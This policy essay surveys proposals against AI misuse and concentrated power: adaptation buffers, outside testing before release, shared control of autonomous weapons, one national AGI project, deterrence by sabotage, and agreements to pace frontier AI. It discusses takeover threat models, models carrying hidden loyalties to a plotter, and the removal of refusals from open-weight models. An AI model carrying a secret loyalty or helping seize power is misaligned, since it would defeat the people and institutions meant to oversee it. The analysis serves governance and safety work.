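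Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, starts from the fact that any lead is temporary. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of reproducing a capability falls so fast that keeping it scarce would require ever more intrusive controls. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*, which society should use to prepare. When the defence takes longer to build than the buffer lasts, people are exposed for

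*time needed to build the defence − length of the buffer.*

A ten-month buffer gives software makers time to finish a four-month repair. But if clean-air equipment takes five years to install, people are exposed for 50 months, and delaying the model's release by another six months only reduces the exposure to 44. Delay therefore helps a lot against hacking but little against a pandemic, unless work on the equipment starts long before anyone builds the model.

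*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts such preparations by whether they help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an attack on a power grid, they might include tighter control of passwords, manual switches that hackers cannot reach, and spare transformers. Most of these measures give nobody new power over users, so they carry unusually little risk of concentrating control. But they cost money, and a company that profits from a model has little reason to pay for other people's protection.

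An adaptation buffer also leaves advanced AI in the control of a few, and the public may not know that the buffer has begun. A developer could at least announce what its model can do without explaining how, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic discoveries.

### Testing before release

Under staged release, a developer still judges its own model. In June Amodei proposed giving part of that judgement to an outside body, using the US aviation regulator as a guide. The body would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers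 would also have to protect their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

The same test is much harder for an open-weight model to pass. A regulator can approve a hosted model along with its safeguards, then order the provider to withdraw it if the safeguards fail. With an open-weight model, testers have to judge what it could do without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and allow for better attack software that someone might write later. The stricter treatment is justified because a release is permanent, but some useful open models would never be released.

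Testing could do a lot to reduce misuse, but Amodei's version does little to prevent domination. None of its four areas covers hidden loyalties, and a developer whose release is blocked can still use the model internally. Forethought's fictional Dr Reeves, for example, would never have applied for a release. The power to block releases also gives a government leverage over AI companies, a serious concern after the events of 2026. Amodei would limit that power to the four risks and wants protection against political favouritism. That protection should include, at a minimum, written reasons for any block and a quick appeal to a court.

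Critics add that testing entrenches large firms. Tests costing $5 million would add 0.5% to the cost of a billion-dollar model but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. David Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes the dispute escalating in August. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms with low revenue or low training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei wanted "rules of the road" that left room for open weights.

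Sacks answered that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same rules, moved ahead. According to Sacks, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

Exemptions are a good answer to the complaint about cost, but as training gets cheaper, those based on spending will let through more dangerous models each year. Exemptions based on ability would avoid this, but they require testing each model. Giving every model a cheap screening test, and the full set of tests only to those that do well, would deal with most of that problem.

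Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even if big chains find the rules easier to follow. China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison is limited, since very few companies can afford to build a frontier model with or without regulation. Kahn also mentions exempting models built for national security, though he suspects this is a bad idea. It would be a very bad one, because a plotter inside the government would most want to leave those models unexamined.

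### Limits on the people who hold the models

Amodei relies on checks on both governments and companies, rather than on testing, to prevent a seizure of power. He writes that neither can safely have full charge of AI. For fully autonomous weapons, he suggests that a court or legal review panel could hold an "off switch", that the weapons could be trained to seek out and obey legitimate authority, or both. He would also ban their use inside the United States, ideally by the police as well as the army.

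Sharing control can sharply reduce the risk. Suppose three officials each have a 1% chance in a given year of wanting to turn the army on the public. If any one of them can command the robots, the yearly risk is about 3%. If two must agree, it is about 0.03%. These figures assume that the three decide independently, and a president who appoints all of them removes most of the protection. Generals may also fear that an enemy could steal the off switch. A ban on domestic use weakens the military less, because the weapons remain available against foreign armies. But the ban needs technical enforcement too, because a law alone would not deter a president planning a coup. And if Davidson is right that a tenth of the robots could carry out a coup while the rest did nothing, the rest would need standing orders to resist.

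Amodei also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have the right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. This would strengthen people against the state without helping terrorists much, since a model can give excellent legal advice while refusing to discuss viruses. The right would be of little use where the courts obey the ruler.

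Outsiders cannot check a company's power if they do not know what it has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing three figures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The compute figure could help expose the conspiracy Davidson fears, in which a leader secretly diverts 1% of the chips, but only if someone verifies it. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That would be a real improvement on auditors who can only question a model from outside, but it is only one company's plan, and the company could presumably dismiss the evaluators unless a law protected them.

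Evaluators with that much access could also look for hidden loyalties, but they would have to examine every new generation of models. No audit can yet prove that a model has no hidden loyalties, so companies also need to make them harder to insert by recording every change to a model's training and requiring several people to approve each change.

Developers can also train models to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power. Forethought's report on coups recommended that models refuse heads of companies and heads of state as well as ordinary users. For that to work, no one person should be able to use or create a "helpful-only" version without refusals. Users of an open-weight model can remove this refusal, but that matters less than removing a refusal to help make viruses, because a plotter who has only an open-weight model has no AI that others can't also get.

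### One national project or several

Governments might find one project easier to supervise than five companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries merged their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

A single project would give thieves fewer systems to attack. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 41%, so a single project would be safer even if its risk were twice that of any one company. Forethought thinks the weights would probably be harder to steal, but it expects the project to attract earlier and more determined attacks, so it does not claim to know whether theft would become less likely.

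The effect on competition is just as hard to predict. Western companies would stop racing one another, but they would also lose the incentive to expose one another's faults. Pooling their chips might extend the American lead over China, which would allow more time for caution later, but it might also prompt China to merge its own projects. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that agreeing on high safety standards may be harder with several projects.

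Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no competitor with the expertise to notice a secret loyalty, and no commercial pressure to sell its best models to the public. It would also be closer to the government, so two centres of power would partly become one. The project's designers could reduce these effects, for instance by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But this would depend on policy, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that adequately explained what would make the project respect its checks once it had become enormously powerful. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, and that effort is better spent improving whichever arrangement comes about than promoting either.

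Rival states might not allow such a project to succeed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state close to gaining unmatched AI would threaten the survival of the others, which could respond by hacking or even bombing its datacentres. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* and hope the threat alone will deter attempts at dominance. To keep the situation stable, they recommend clear warnings, more openness about datacentres and building them far from cities.

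They also want the great powers to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, as those powers have tried to do with nuclear materials. Governments would track advanced chips, perhaps using chips that report their own location, and make companies guard their weights. Companies would screen for malicious use, much as DNA suppliers check orders for known pathogens. Unlike Toner, Hendrycks and colleagues think it is worth trying to keep dangerous AI scarce. Their plan is stronger against attackers who need a large datacentre than against those who need only a few chips. Guarding weights also does nothing to restrict a model its developer has published.

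Like nuclear deterrence, mutual sabotage might stop one state from ruling the others, but it would not protect citizens from their own government. A handful of powers would decide who counted as a rogue actor, and most countries would have no say.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four possible futures on several dangers, including misuse and "bad lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the means to halt advanced AI worldwide.

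| Future | Misuse | Bad lock-in | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Medium | Low |
| US national project | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are the judgement of two people who strongly prefer the first row, but even they rated none of the four rows low on both misuse and lock-in. A body able to halt AI everywhere would hold a great deal of power.

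### Agreements to slow down

Slowing AI progress would give society more time to prepare for both dangers. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counts 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In the statement, which Clark reproduces, they warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that work. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, not an immediate slowdown.

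AI labs turned to government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Countries are in the same position. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

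On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

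Their suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The training process measures nearly the same thing as *loss*, and the two are related by

*perplexity = e^loss,*

where loss is the average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better. Pachocki had published OpenAI's own scores a few days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his admission that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He also quotes an employee of METR who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than compute, because a large part of recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

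Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it leaves out much of what makes them capable. It is also easy to manipulate, and a cap on it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

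Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress a cap would fail to prevent. Ivanov compared open-weight models with the same first-stage perplexity and found that their scores on a general capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (margin of error 35 to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so an improvement that now takes a year would take up to about 23 months.

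An agreed limit that worked would reduce both dangers. Users would get dangerous abilities later, when more defences were in place, and the leaders' advantage would shrink as everyone else reached the limit. But a company or state that secretly broke the agreement would gain more than it could in an open race, because its rivals would have stopped advancing. An agreement without inspection could therefore produce the exclusive advantage that makes a seizure of power possible, so the evaluators Anthropic has promised would matter more under an agreement than they do now.

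Such pacts might also strengthen the firms that write them. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that *Pacing the Frontier* could make a small circle of companies indispensable both to defining the dangers and to writing the rules. He thinks the statement and July's open-weights letter point to the same two-tier arrangement, in which AI spreads throughout society while a few companies keep control of the most advanced systems. OpenAI accepts the principle behind this objection. Its *Introducing AI Futures* rejects control of the economy by any "one company or oligopoly", and its *People must remain in control of the future*, the text of Altman and Brockman's proposal, credits competition with helping to prevent concentrated power. However, the same proposal calls for competitors to agree on how good their products may become.

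Competitors have abused such agreements before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to hold back equipment that would make exhaust cleaner. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem. They settled the case that year without admitting guilt.

AI companies have better reasons to cooperate, since a slower race could protect people who never buy their products. Whether a pact would make those companies more powerful depends largely on who sets the limits. The pact could restrain the firms that signed it if the limits were set by a public body that included members from countries with no frontier company. It would also need to let newcomers build up to the same limit on the same terms, or it would help the leading companies keep their position.
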